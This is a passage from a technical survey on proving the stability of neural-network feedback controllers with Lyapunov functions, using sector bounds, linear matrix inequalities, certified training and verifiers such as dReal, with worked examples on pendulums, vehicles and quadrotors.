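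Since z and u are linear in x and a, the left-hand side is a quadratic form in x and a. It is negative for all nonzero (x, a) exactly when its matrix is negative definite. The entries of that matrix are linear in the unknowns P and λ, so this condition is the linear matrix inequality. A deep network gives the same kind of condition as a shallow one, with more neurons in a, because the nesting of activation functions has become a set of linear equations.

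### Keeping the ellipsoid where the sectors hold

The local sectors hold only while every pre-activation stays in its interval, so a second inequality has to keep the state where that is true. The certified region is the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. If w is the row of W₁ that belongs to a first-layer neuron, the largest value of wx on the ellipsoid is √(wP⁻¹wᵀ). The neuron's pre-activation therefore stays within z̄ of its equilibrium value if

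wP⁻¹wᵀ ≤ z̄².

This condition contains the inverse of P, but it is equivalent to requiring that the matrix with rows (z̄², w) and (wᵀ, P) be positive semidefinite, which is linear in P. Only the first layer needs these conditions, because interval propagation derives the other layers' intervals from the first. The step-by-step induction described earlier then shows that every trajectory starting in the ellipsoid stays there. To make the ellipsoid large, the solver can minimise the trace of P, which is a convex problem.

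A larger z̄ gives the ellipsoid more room, as described earlier, but the sectors may become so wide that no P exists.

If the activation functions are smooth and the linearised loop has all its eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude, some choice of intervals always makes the matrix inequality solvable. As the intervals shrink, each tight sector narrows to the tangent at the equilibrium, and the matrix inequality becomes the ordinary linear stability test. A ReLU whose kink is at the equilibrium has no tangent there, and its sector remains [0, 1] however small the interval.

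### The running example

In the running example, x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) − tanh(x(k)), there is one neuron with z = x and u = −a. With V = px², the first inequality is

p(1.1x − a)² − px² + λ(a − αx)(x − a) < 0.

The global sector [0, 1] includes a gain of zero (α = 0), so a = 0 satisfies the sector bound. This choice removes the controller and leaves 0.21px², which is positive because the plant is unstable without feedback, so the test fails. The test also fails for any other unstable linear plant if all the network's sectors include zero and the controller has no direct linear path from state to input.

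On the interval from −3 to 3, the lower slope is about 0.33. Taking p = 1 and λ = 4, the left-hand side becomes

−1.11x² + 3.12xa − 3a²,

which is negative unless x and a are both zero, because 4 × 1.11 × 3 = 13.3 is larger than 3.12² = 9.7. Dividing p and λ by 9 changes nothing in this inequality and makes the ellipsoid px² ≤ 1 equal to the interval |x| ≤ 3, so the second inequality also holds.

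How far can the interval extend? Setting a = αx shows that the test needs 1.1 − α < 1, or α > 0.1. This is also sufficient, since a suitable λ exists for every α between 0.1 and 1. The condition on the interval is therefore

tanh(z̄)/z̄ > 0.1,

which holds up to z̄ = 9.99999996. The method recovers the whole region of attraction.

This result is an exception, because adding one quadratic constraint with a multiplier loses nothing, but adding several can. The sectors also treat neurons as unrelated even when they are related. Suppose we write the same controller with two neurons, as u = −2 tanh(x) + tanh(x). The sectors allow the first neuron to take its smallest gain, α, while the second takes its largest, 1. The controller's overall gain could then be as low as 2α − 1, and keeping that above 0.1 requires α > 0.55. The certified region shrinks to at most about ±1.7, although the controller's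 output is the same at every state.

### A pendulum with a limited motor

Yin and colleagues tested the method on the inverted pendulum with the 0.7 newton-metre torque limit. The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Its controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained it by reinforcement learning and fixed all biases at zero so that the upright position is an equilibrium.

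The pendulum's equation contains sin θ, so the plant isn't linear. But sin θ equals θ minus a remainder, θ − sin θ, which can be treated like another activation function. For angles within 0.73 radians, the remainder lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. The torque limit of 0.7 also has a sector. If the largest torque the network can command is ū, the limited torque is always between 0.7/ū and 1 times the commanded torque.

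The solver found an ellipse of starting angles and speeds from which the pendulum provably settles upright. The result holds for the non-linear pendulum with the torque limit, but the case is fairly easy. The first-layer pre-activations stay within ±0.1, where the sector of tanh is [0.997, 1], so the first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. The friction is also heavy enough that, without control, a small deviation from upright takes about half a second to double. The motor could hold the pendulum still up to about 72 degrees from upright, and the ellipse cannot extend past 42 degrees, where the assumed range of angles ends.

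### Integral quadratic constraints

A sector bound restricts one moment at a time. Some facts about a system connect several moments, such as a delay or a limit on how fast an activation function can change. An *integral quadratic constraint* expresses such a fact as an inequality for a sum over time. A small linear system, the filter, takes the input and output of the uncertain element and produces a signal r, and the constraint is

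Σ r(k)ᵀ M r(k) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from step 0 to step N and the inequality holds for every N. A sector bound is the special case without a filter in which every single term is at least zero.

These constraints enter the matrix inequality in the same way as the sector bounds, except that V also depends on the filter's state. Adding the inequality over the first N steps cancels the intermediate values of V and shows that V never exceeds its starting value, though it may still rise at some steps.

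The *off-by-one* constraint describes the slope of an activation function. A sector allows a neuron's activation to jump from one line to the other between two steps even if its pre-activation has barely changed, which tanh cannot do. Suppose the slope lies between m and 1 on the interval, and let d(k) = z(k) − a(k), with d(−1) = 0. Then

Σ (a(k) − m z(k)) (d(k) − d(k−1)) ≥ 0.

This holds because a − mz and d both increase with z. If F is the area under the graph of a − mz plotted against d, each term is at least F(d(k)) − F(d(k−1)). These differences add up to F(d(N)), which is never negative.

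Yin and colleagues measured the benefit on a car that keeps its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The four state variables are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rate of change of each. The controller again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle cannot exceed 30 degrees. They trained the controller on curved roads and analysed it on a straight one. To represent an imperfect actuator, they added an unknown linear system that can change the steering input by up to a tenth.

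With first-layer intervals of ±0.6, adding the slope constraint raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The certified region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it became about 1.85 times as large. The slope constraint also let the test succeed on intervals as wide as ±1.4, compared with ±0.67 without it. The lower slope of the first layer's sector could therefore fall to 0.63 instead of 0.87.

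The filter adds one state per neuron because it has to store each neuron's previous value. With 64 neurons, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix to a 68 × 68 one, even without counting other filters, and the number of unknown entries rises from 10 to 2,346.

### Training controllers under the constraint

If the weights are fixed, the inequalities are convex in P and λ. During training the weights are unknown as well, and the inequality multiplies them by P and λ, so it is no longer convex. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, deal with this by a *loop transformation*. They write each activation as the middle line of its sector plus a remainder:

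a = ½(α + β)z + ½(β − α)e, with |e| ≤ |z|.

In the running example on [−3, 3], this gives a = 0.665x + 0.335e. The next state is 0.435x − 0.335e, whose magnitude is at most 0.77|x|, so stability follows directly.

For a whole network, let M be the matrix that maps x and the remainders to the next state and the pre-activations. If S is the block-diagonal matrix made of P and the multipliers, the stability condition is that MᵀSM − S be negative definite. M is built from the plant's matrices and a matrix N, which maps x and the remainders to the control input and the pre-activations. With the new unknowns Q = S⁻¹ and L = NQ, the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality in Q and L. The N given by the network's weights must still equal LQ⁻¹, and this constraint is not convex. The algorithm therefore alternates between a gradient step that improves the network's imitation of an expert controller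 and a convex step that enforces stability and enlarges the ellipsoid. A penalty reduces the mismatch between the results of the two steps.

They applied this to a linearised pendulum, a linearised model of a small-scale airliner and the car. For the airliner, both trained networks had larger certified regions than the linear expert they imitated. For the car, giving the region's size five times as much weight in training enlarged its volume by about 10 per cent, but the network then followed the expert less closely. Simulating 500 steps took about 0.012 seconds with the network and 0.38 seconds with the expert, which used model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead.

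When training ended, the weights did not exactly match the stability conditions. The mismatch, measured as the norm of a matrix difference, was 0.17 for the pendulum and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers. A strict guarantee therefore requires running the test for fixed networks on the final weights. Yin and colleagues also set all biases to zero to keep the equilibrium in place, which they call "arguably an underuse of NNs".

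Gu and colleagues enforce stability throughout the training of their recurrent controllers. After each gradient step, they move the parameters to the nearest point in a convex set that guarantees stability. They make the set convex by replacing inverse matrices with linear expressions based on the previous step's values. For single numbers, this replacement uses the inequality 1/q ≥ 2p − p²q, which holds for all positive p and q and becomes an equality when q = 1/p. The set excludes some stabilising controllers.

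Experiments compared the method with ordinary policy-gradient training on six simulated tasks, from a pendulum to a 39-node power grid, using three random seeds per task. Without the stability step, the trained controllers let the state diverge from some starting points in every task except car steering, where the plant is stable by itself.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A *recurrent equilibrium network* generalises both feed-forward and recurrent networks by letting the activations appear on both sides of their own equation:

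a = φ(Da + Cξ + Ey),

where ξ is the network's memory and y the measurement. Computing a is like running a network with infinitely many identical layers until its output stops changing. The equation need not have exactly one solution. For example, a = tanh(da) has only the solution 0 if d is below 1, but if d = 2 it also has solutions at about ±0.96, and the controller's output is then ambiguous.

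In *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) prove that the stability inequality itself rules out this ambiguity, provided the activation functions obey slope limits matching their sectors. If the plant is linear, they also find a change of variables that makes the inequality convex without excluding any parameters that satisfy the original condition. This improves on the approximation Gu and colleagues use.

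Their controllers work with the global sector [0, 1] even on unstable plants, because a direct linear path from the measurement to the input still provides feedback when every activation is zero. On a pendulum, a network with four tanh neurons achieved slightly more reward than an ordinary recurrent controller with eight. The guaranteed convergence was slow, since the bound on the state shrinks by only 0.1 per cent per step of 0.02 seconds and so takes about 14 seconds to halve.

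### Semialgebraic descriptions

Sectors describe ReLU networks without biases poorly. For example, the plant of the running example can use the controller u = −y₁ + y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). This controller equals −x, so the loop is x(k+1) = 0.1 x(k), which is stable. But the test fails because the sector of each neuron is [0, 1] on every interval, which allows y₁ = y₂ = 0 for any x. The sectors don't capture that one of the two neurons is always active when x is not zero.

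A *semialgebraic* description, which consists of polynomial equations and inequalities, captures this fact. For the two neurons, the exact description of ReLU given earlier supplies the equations y₁(y₁ − x) = 0 and y₂(y₂ + x) = 0. It also states that y₁, y₂, y₁ − x and y₂ + x are never negative. From the two equations it follows that

(y₁ − y₂ − x)² = −y₁y₂ − (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x).

Both products on the right are non-negative, so the square must be zero and y₁ − y₂ = x. Multiplying constraints from different neurons therefore recovers the true controller.

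Korda introduced a method that automates such arguments, and Detailleur and colleagues extend it. The method expresses the decrease in V as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints, and uses a semidefinite program to search for the coefficients. V may depend on the neurons' activations as well as on the state, so it can have a different quadratic form on each linear piece of a ReLU network.

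With so much freedom, a local search can return a function that doesn't prove stability. Detailleur and colleagues give the example x(k+1) = 2x(k) with V = (x² − 4)²/5. For |x| ≤ ½, V is positive and falls at every step even though the state moves away from zero. This can happen because V has a peak at the equilibrium instead of a minimum. Earlier methods avoided the problem by allowing only V = xᵀPx in local searches. Detailleur and colleagues allow a larger class of functions in which every term has its minimum at the equilibrium.

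They also propose requiring the region to be forward-invariant, and prove that any V the search finds is then valid. The combined problem is not convex, so they start with a small ellipsoid from the linearised loop and enlarge the region through a sequence of semidefinite programs, none of which can make it smaller.

Polynomials can only enclose the tanh curve, for example by requiring that y lie between −1 and 1 and that y(z − y) ≥ 0. Detailleur and colleagues designed a substitute that polynomials can describe exactly, cz/√(1 + c²z²) with c = 1.171. An extra variable, equal to √(1/c² + z²), turns the square root into polynomial equations. They also prove that the method applies to recurrent equilibrium networks, by adding the network's memory to the plant's state.

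### Positive systems and reaction–diffusion

Some plants have a structure that makes the test simpler. A linear system is *positive* if its matrix has no negative entries, so that non-negative states stay non-negative. Aizerman's conjecture is true for important classes of positive systems. Suppose the loop is x(k+1) = M(κ)x(k), where κ contains the neurons' current gains, and no entry of M(κ) is ever negative or larger than the same entry of a stable matrix M̄. Taking absolute values component by component gives

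|x(k+1)| ≤ M̄ |x(k)|,

so the state converges however the gains change. One eigenvalue calculation then replaces the search for P. The running example has this structure, with M(κ) = 1.1 − κ and κ between α and 1. Its worst gain is simply the smallest one.

Sectors can also be used when the state is a function of position, as in a *reaction–diffusion* system, where a quantity spreads along a rod while growing or shrinking at each point. Let w(s, t) be the temperature deviation at position s on a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero, with

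∂w/∂t = ∂²w/∂s² + 12w − 5 tanh(w).

The last term is a controller that acts at every point. Without it the deviation grows, because 12 exceeds π², the rate at which diffusion damps the slowest-decaying profile. If V is half the integral of w² along the rod and α is the lower slope of the sector, then

V̇ ≤ (12 − π² − 5α) ∫ w² ds.

This is negative if α > 0.426, which holds while |w| stays below about 2.3 at every point. But a small V does not guarantee that bound on |w|, because a tall, narrow spike in w adds little to the integral.

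We can close the gap by using half the integral of (∂w/∂s)² instead. The same calculation requires the slope of tanh, rather than its sector, to stay above 0.426, which holds for |w| ≤ 0.99. A profile that is zero at both ends can reach height h only if the integral of (∂w/∂s)² is at least 4h². Therefore, every starting profile for which that integral is at most 3.92 stays within the limit and converges to zero.

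### Conservatism and computing cost

A stable loop can fail the test, because the sectors allow many combinations of activations that never occur in the network. The search also covers only quadratic functions, unless it uses the richer semialgebraic form. A quadratic V gives an ellipsoidal estimate of the region of attraction, which may fit the true region badly, and some stable loops have no quadratic Lyapunov function.

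The computing time depends on which quantities are unknown. For a fixed network, sectors add one multiplier per neuron, or 64 in the pendulum test. P has only six distinct entries, because the pendulum has two state components and a slope constraint on θ − sin θ adds a third. In training, the matrix L has a row and a column for every neuron, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. Yin and colleagues note in the imitation-learning paper that the solver's time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the number of neurons in a large network therefore makes each convex step about 64 times slower.

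This limits the size of the networks that such methods can train. The pendulum controller in that paper has 20 neurons, and its matrix L has 462 entries. With 64 neurons, as in the earlier pendulum controller, L would have 4,290 entries and each step would take roughly 800 times as long. Gu and colleagues point out that the extra computation is needed only in training, since the finished controller runs like any other network. Methods that only verify a fixed network can handle larger ones, as Korda's results with several hundred neurons show.

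## How is a Lyapunov function found for a neural controller?

The mismatch between the ellipsoids of a quadratic V and the true region of attraction gets worse as the number of states grows. Put n copies of the running example side by side, with no influence on one another. Each component converges if it starts between −x̄ and x̄, so the region of attraction is a cube. The largest ellipsoid inside a cube is a ball, which fills 79 per cent of it for n = 2, 8 per cent for n = 6 and only 0.03 per cent for n = 12. The function

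V(x) = max(|x₁|, …, |xₙ|)

certifies the whole cube, because the largest magnitude shrinks at every step. It is also a small ReLU network, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and max(y, z) = y + ReLU(z − y).

In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause made V itself a neural network because of this mismatch of shapes. Higher-degree polynomials can take more shapes than quadratics, but the usual search for them requires polynomial dynamics and a list of terms fixed in advance. Chang, Roohi and Gao point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) that some very simple systems are globally asymptotically stable but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A neural network is not restricted to polynomial terms, but the convex search for P no longer applies, so V has to be trained.

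### Networks that are positive by design

If V is the difference g(x) − g(0) for an ordinary network g, it is zero at the equilibrium but may be negative elsewhere, so its positivity needs a separate proof. A simple repair is

V(x) = |g(x) − g(0)| + ε‖x‖₁, with ε > 0,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. The first term is never negative and the second is positive away from zero, so V is positive whatever the weights are. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, test a variant with ReLU in place of the absolute value. Where g is below g(0), that variant leaves only the fixed term ε‖x‖₁, and training cannot shape it.

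Such a V has kinks, where its gradient is undefined. This doesn't matter in discrete time, but the continuous-time condition uses the gradient. Chang and colleagues therefore use smooth tanh networks. This architecture doesn't guarantee a positive V, so they train V to be positive and verify this in the final check.

Richards and colleagues use V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), which is zero only where the network φ outputs zero. To ensure that φ outputs zero only at the origin, they leave out the biases and make each layer at least as wide as the one before it. The top block of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, which is always invertible. The activation function must also be zero only at zero, which allows tanh and leaky ReLU but excludes ReLU.

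An *input-convex network* computes

zₖ = ReLU(Aₖ zₖ₋₁ + Bₖ x + bₖ),

where Aₖ has no negative entries. Every neuron is then a convex function of x, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying ReLU both preserve convexity. Ledesma Martin and Pauli turn the output h into V(x) = ReLU(h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖². This V rises along every straight line out of the equilibrium, so its sublevel sets have no holes and no detached islands. But they are always convex, and cannot follow a region of attraction whose boundary bends inwards.

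A *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*, or PLNet, has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². The inner network G has as many outputs as inputs and satisfies

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖

for all x and y, with 0 < μ ≤ ν. It alternates layers that preserve distances with layers that have such limits of their own, and μ and ν are the products of the layers' limits. Setting y = 0 gives a quadratic bound on either side:

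½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

The sublevel set V ≤ c therefore contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside one of radius √(2c)/μ. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the outer ball is four times as wide as the inner one. If V falls by a fraction κ at every step, the bounds also give

‖x(k)‖ ≤ (ν/μ)(1 − κ)^(k/2) ‖x(0)‖,

which is exponential stability with explicit constants. The name comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, here ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2μ²V. It means that V is flat only at the equilibrium and has no second valley where training or a trajectory could mislead us, although its sublevel sets need not be convex.

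### The training loop

Training adjusts the weights of V, and usually those of the controller too, to minimise a loss that measures how badly the Lyapunov conditions fail. Chang and colleagues call theirs the *Lyapunov risk*. For N sampled states it is

(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

If V is positive by design, only the decrease term remains. In discrete time, Ledesma Martin and Pauli write it as

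ReLU( V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ ),

where δ ≥ 0 is the drop they ask for. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Sample states from a box around the equilibrium.
2. Take gradient steps on the weights to reduce the loss at those states.
3. Search the box for *counterexamples*, states where a condition still fails.
4. Add them to the training set and go back to step 2, until the search finds none and a verifier confirms the result.

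The running example is small enough to follow this by hand. Let the controller be u = −w tanh(x) with an adjustable weight w, let V = |x|, and suppose we want to certify |x| ≤ 8. At each step V falls by

w tanh|x| − 0.1|x|.

If training starts with w = 0.5 and the samples 1, 2 and 4, V decreases at all three. With δ = 0, the loss is therefore already zero and training changes nothing. The loop still diverges when it starts from any state beyond about 5.

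The usual search for counterexamples starts at random states and moves uphill on the violation, which here is 0.1|x| − 0.5 tanh|x|. Starting from x = 4, the search climbs to the edge of the box at x = 8, where V rises by 0.3. Starting from x = 1, it moves to zero and finds no violation, so a practical search needs many starting points and can still miss a violation. Once x = 8 is in the training set, the loss there is about 0.8 − w, and gradient steps push w above 0.8. If they stop at w = 0.85, the drop in V is 0.85 tanh(x) − 0.1x, which is zero at 0, positive at 8 and concave in between, so V now falls everywhere in the box except at 0.

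This last argument, about the shape of the curve, is the proof. Zero loss was not a proof in the first round and would not be one in the second, because the loss depends on finitely many states and the Lyapunov conditions can fail between them. An image classifier may still be useful if it makes a few errors on unseen pictures, but a single state that violates the conditions can let trajectories escape from the sublevel set. An average loss of zero over every state in the region would rule out violations, since V and its rate of change are continuous, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a typical network.

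Another weakness of the Lyapunov risk is that it is exactly zero when V = 0 everywhere. The final check rejects this V because it requires strict positivity, but training may drift towards a V that is nearly as flat. When V is an ordinary network, Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore also penalise it for falling below ρ min(‖x‖, κ), where ρ and κ are positive constants. This forces V to rise at some minimum rate near the equilibrium. A positive δ similarly leaves some slack between the samples, but the condition cannot be satisfied right next to the equilibrium, where V is itself smaller than δ.

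### Why training starts from a linear-quadratic regulator

Joint training from random weights often fails to converge, according to Ledesma Martin and Pauli. A random controller may well make the loop unstable, and then no valid V exists for the other network to learn. Training therefore usually starts from the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear feedback u = −Kx that minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time for the linearised plant. The matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort, respectively.

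For the running example with Q = 1 and R = 10, the calculation gives K ≈ 0.37, so the linear loop is x(k+1) ≈ 0.73 x(k). It also gives a Lyapunov function for that loop, V ≈ 5.07x².

Chang and colleagues initialize the controller with the LQR solution and V randomly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train in three phases. First the controller learns to imitate the LQR for 1,000 training passes, then V adapts to that controller for 500, and finally both train together in rounds of 500. After each round, they try to verify the result.

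### What the early methods achieved

Richards and colleagues took the controller as given and trained only V. Their method finds the largest sublevel set V ≤ c on which the decrease condition holds, then takes a slightly larger one. It simulates the system for a fixed number of steps from states in the gap between the two sets, and labels a state safe if it ends up inside V ≤ c, from where convergence is certain. It then retrains V so that the safe states fall inside the set and the others stay outside. On a simulated pendulum under a torque-limited LQR controller, the resulting set matched the true region of attraction better than an ellipse or a polynomial did. Richards and colleagues don't guarantee that the set grows in every round or that it approaches the true region.

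To certify each set, Richards and colleagues evaluated the decrease condition on a grid with the stricter requirement

V(g(x)) − V(x) < −Lτ.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the left-hand side and τ limits how far any state can be from the nearest grid point. Chang and colleagues describe this as checking relaxed conditions by sampling. That seems unfair, because if L is correct, the inequality at the grid points proves the decrease at every state they cover. The method's weakness is that it needs many grid points.

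Chang and colleagues trained the controller together with V, in continuous time, and replaced the grid with a *falsifier*, a constraint solver called dReal. It either proves that no counterexample exists outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium, or returns a state that violates the conditions or comes close to violating them. States that only come close are harmless as extra training points. The certified regions were 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of the LQR controllers, on tasks ranging from a pendulum to a balancing humanoid. The controllers were almost always linear, and only V was a deep network. For the humanoid and a ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so the guarantee for those two is somewhat weaker than the one in the theorem.

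In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a more basic error in the published code, which uses a controller without biases for a vehicle following a circular path. Such a controller steers straight ahead when the vehicle is exactly on the path, but the vehicle must keep turning to stay on a circle. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the certificate is invalid. They found the same kind of error in a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab. One of its released controllers outputs 0.37 at the target of a double integrator (a mass driven by a force), where the correct output is zero.

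Li and colleagues also object to the counterexample loop itself. In their experience, it can only refine a controller and a V that already nearly work. Without a good start, counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them.

### Training on boxes instead of points

Even when counterexample training succeeds, the result can be hard to verify, because nothing in the loss rewards networks on which the verifier's bounds are tight. *Certified training* puts those bounds into the loss. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes the version for control, which divides the region into boxes and has α,β-CROWN compute for each box B a lower bound m(B) on the quantity that has to be positive, such as V(x) − V(g(x)). The loss is the average of

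ReLU(−m(B)).

CROWN's bounds consist of ordinary matrix operations, so gradients can pass through them to the weights. If training cannot raise the bound above zero on some box, the method splits that box and continues with the pieces. The loss still includes counterexamples to help guide training.

Zero loss now means much more than it did with samples, since a non-negative bound covers every state in its box. In the running example with w = 0.85, the interval lower bound for the drop on the box [0.5, 8] is

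0.85 tanh(0.5) − 0.1 × 8 ≈ −0.41,

although V does fall throughout the box. Splitting at 3 gives bounds of about 0.09 and 0.05, which prove it.

On a six-state model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, networks from certified training were five times faster to verify than those from counterexample training, according to the tutorial. Certified training takes more computation, however, because it has to compute bounds for every box in a batch at each step.

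### Enlarging the certified region

A valid V can certify a region too small to be useful, so most methods add a term to the loss that rewards a larger region. Chang and colleagues add one that controls how fast V rises with distance from the equilibrium. A more direct method is to choose states that the region should cover and penalise each by max(0, V(x) − c), which is zero when the state is inside the sublevel set V(x) ≤ c. Richards and colleagues apply this penalty to the states they label as safe using simulations.

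The choice of candidates matters because some can't be covered. In the running example, no controller with outputs between −1 and 1 can cover x = 12, so the penalty for missing it only conflicts with the decrease condition. Knowing where the region of attraction ends would help us choose, but an ordinary Lyapunov function doesn't give that boundary.

A theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov describes a function that does. Suppose W is zero at the equilibrium and between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, tends to 1 at the boundary of A and far away, and satisfies

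∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where f is the closed loop and Ψ is positive except at the equilibrium. Then A is exactly the region of attraction. Li and colleagues use the choice of Ψ for which the solution is

W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

where x(t) is the trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the deviation over all time. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W = 1.

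For the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³, with a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²) and

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

This function reaches 1 at x = ±1, the boundary of the region of attraction. The function ½x² also certifies that region, but its shape does not change at ±1.

The method of Li and colleagues trains V to behave like W. Its controller has a built-in output limit and gives the correct output at the target. The first of two stages works as follows:

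- **Sampling.** Half the training states lie inside the current estimate of the region and half where V is close to 1, and gradient steps find both kinds. Uniform sampling would rarely hit the inside, because for a cart balancing a pole the final region fills less than 1 per cent of the training box.
- **Loss.** V has to satisfy Zubov's equation and match the formula for W. Instead of simulating until convergence, the method simulates for a short time T and uses V's own value at x(T) in place of the rest of the integral. About 50 steps of a millisecond are often enough. A separate term trains the controller to make V fall faster.
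- **Expansion.** Training starts in a small box. From time to time the method simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and enlarges the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories pass through. For a double integrator, the box grew from ±1 in both components to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in speed.

The second stage is ordinary counterexample training, for which the first stage provides a good starting point. On the cart-pole, both stages were necessary. Training with random sampling or with counterexamples alone failed in every run. The first stage alone gave regions from which all simulated trajectories converged, but a verifier could not confirm any of them. With both stages, every run passed formal verification.

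Li and colleagues compared their regions with those of three discrete-time methods: the 2023 method of Wu and colleagues, the 2024 method of Yang and colleagues, and certified training by Shi and colleagues. They ran each method with five random seeds and report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than the baselines'. In their table, however, the gain over the best baseline is only 2.3 times for the double integrator, 2.9 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 3.8 for a pendulum with a weak motor. It is 5 to 6 times for three other two-dimensional problems, 330 times for the cart-pole and about 380 times for a small vertical-take-off aircraft.

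The factor of 150,000 is the increase in six-dimensional volume for the planar quadrotor, so the region is on average about 7.3 times as wide in each direction. Most of the gain comes from using a larger box. The earlier methods used a box with a total volume of about 2,700 for this quadrotor, while the new region has a volume of 6.6 million. Even a region that filled the old box would be about 2,400 times smaller than the new one.

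More seriously, nobody has proved the quadrotor's region of attraction. A gradient search found no counterexamples in it, but the verifier could confirm only that a smaller sublevel set is forward-invariant. The aircraft's region is also unproved and passed only the search. For a 12-state quadrotor, the search still found counterexamples after long training, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. Only the gains for the two-dimensional problems and the cart-pole have a formal proof, which excludes a small set around the target, less than 0.1 per cent of the region.

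### How much the architecture of V matters

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the structured networks against a plain quadratic V on a pendulum with a 6 newton-metre motor and on a vehicle following a circle of 10 metres radius at 2 metres per second. The neural Vs had between 321 and 342 parameters, and every controller was a ReLU network with 177 parameters. After training, they tried to enlarge the verified box without retraining by verifying one square ring after another around it, stopping at the first failure. The table gives the mean certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion, with failed runs counted as zero.

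| Form of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| ReLU difference plus ε‖x‖₁ | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Input-convex plus ε‖x‖² | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Input-convex plus ε‖x‖₁ | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The PLNet certified the largest region on the pendulum by a wide margin. On path tracking, its certified region was slightly larger than the quadratic's in the original box, but after expansion the quadratic's was more than twice as large. The other four networks did worse than the quadratic in every column. So making V a neural network does not by itself enlarge the certified region, even though a network can take many more shapes than a quadratic.

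A second experiment suggests why. Ledesma Martin and Pauli fixed μ at 0.5 and varied ν from 1 to 16, where larger values let the sublevel sets become more elongated. On both problems, the regions were largest at ν = 1, the setting that keeps the sets roundest. On the pendulum, the expanded area fell from 1,511 at ν = 1 to 232 at ν = 16, though they ran each setting only once.

These problems may not need a flexible V. The pendulum's motor can exert about eight times gravity's largest torque, so the true region of attraction probably extends well beyond the verified box. The certified region is then the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box, which is square, and a round set fills a square better than a long or irregular one. A weaker motor would bring the true boundary inside the box, and a flexible V should then help more because it can follow an irregular boundary.

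## How is the decrease condition checked at every state, and how large a system can be handled?

Training ends with a controller and a function V for which a search has found no counterexample. A verifier then has to prove that none exists. It turns the decrease condition around and looks for a state x ≠ 0 in a box B with

V(g(x)) ≥ V(x).

If the verifier rules out every such state, V falls throughout the box. Three kinds of verifier do this, and they differ in which functions they accept and how well they scale to large networks and many state components.

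### Satisfiability solvers over the real numbers

A *satisfiability solver* determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula. Much of the work on neural Lyapunov functions uses dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013. It keeps a box of possible values and uses each constraint to remove parts that cannot contain a solution. When the constraints can't remove any more, it splits the box and continues with the pieces.

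In the running example with V = |x|, we search for a state between 0.5 and 8 at which V does not decrease, which means 0.1x ≥ tanh(x). On this interval tanh(x) is at least 0.462, so any solution must have x ≥ 4.62. But for x ≥ 4.62, tanh(x) is at least 0.9998, so any solution must have x ≥ 9.998. That is outside the interval, so there is no solution, and these two cuts prove that V decreases at every state from 0.5 to 8.

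No algorithm can decide every formula that contains functions such as sine, so dReal works with a tolerance δ that the user chooses. An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that the formula has no solution. An answer of "δ-satisfiable" means only that a solution exists once we loosen the inequalities by δ. For example, the function V still falls by about 0.0001 at x = 9.999, so this state is not a counterexample, but with δ = 0.001 dReal may return it as one.

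dReal accepts polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials, so the equations of a pendulum and a tanh network can go in unchanged. The difficulty is the length of the formula. Yang and colleagues observe that such solvers reach their limits when the plant, the controller, the sensor model, the state estimator and V are all nested inside one another. The solver treats the result as one long formula and makes little use of the network's layers.

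### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer linear program describes a ReLU network exactly by giving each undecided neuron a binary variable. Suppose interval propagation shows that a pre-activation z lies between L < 0 and U > 0. The activation y = ReLU(z) then satisfies

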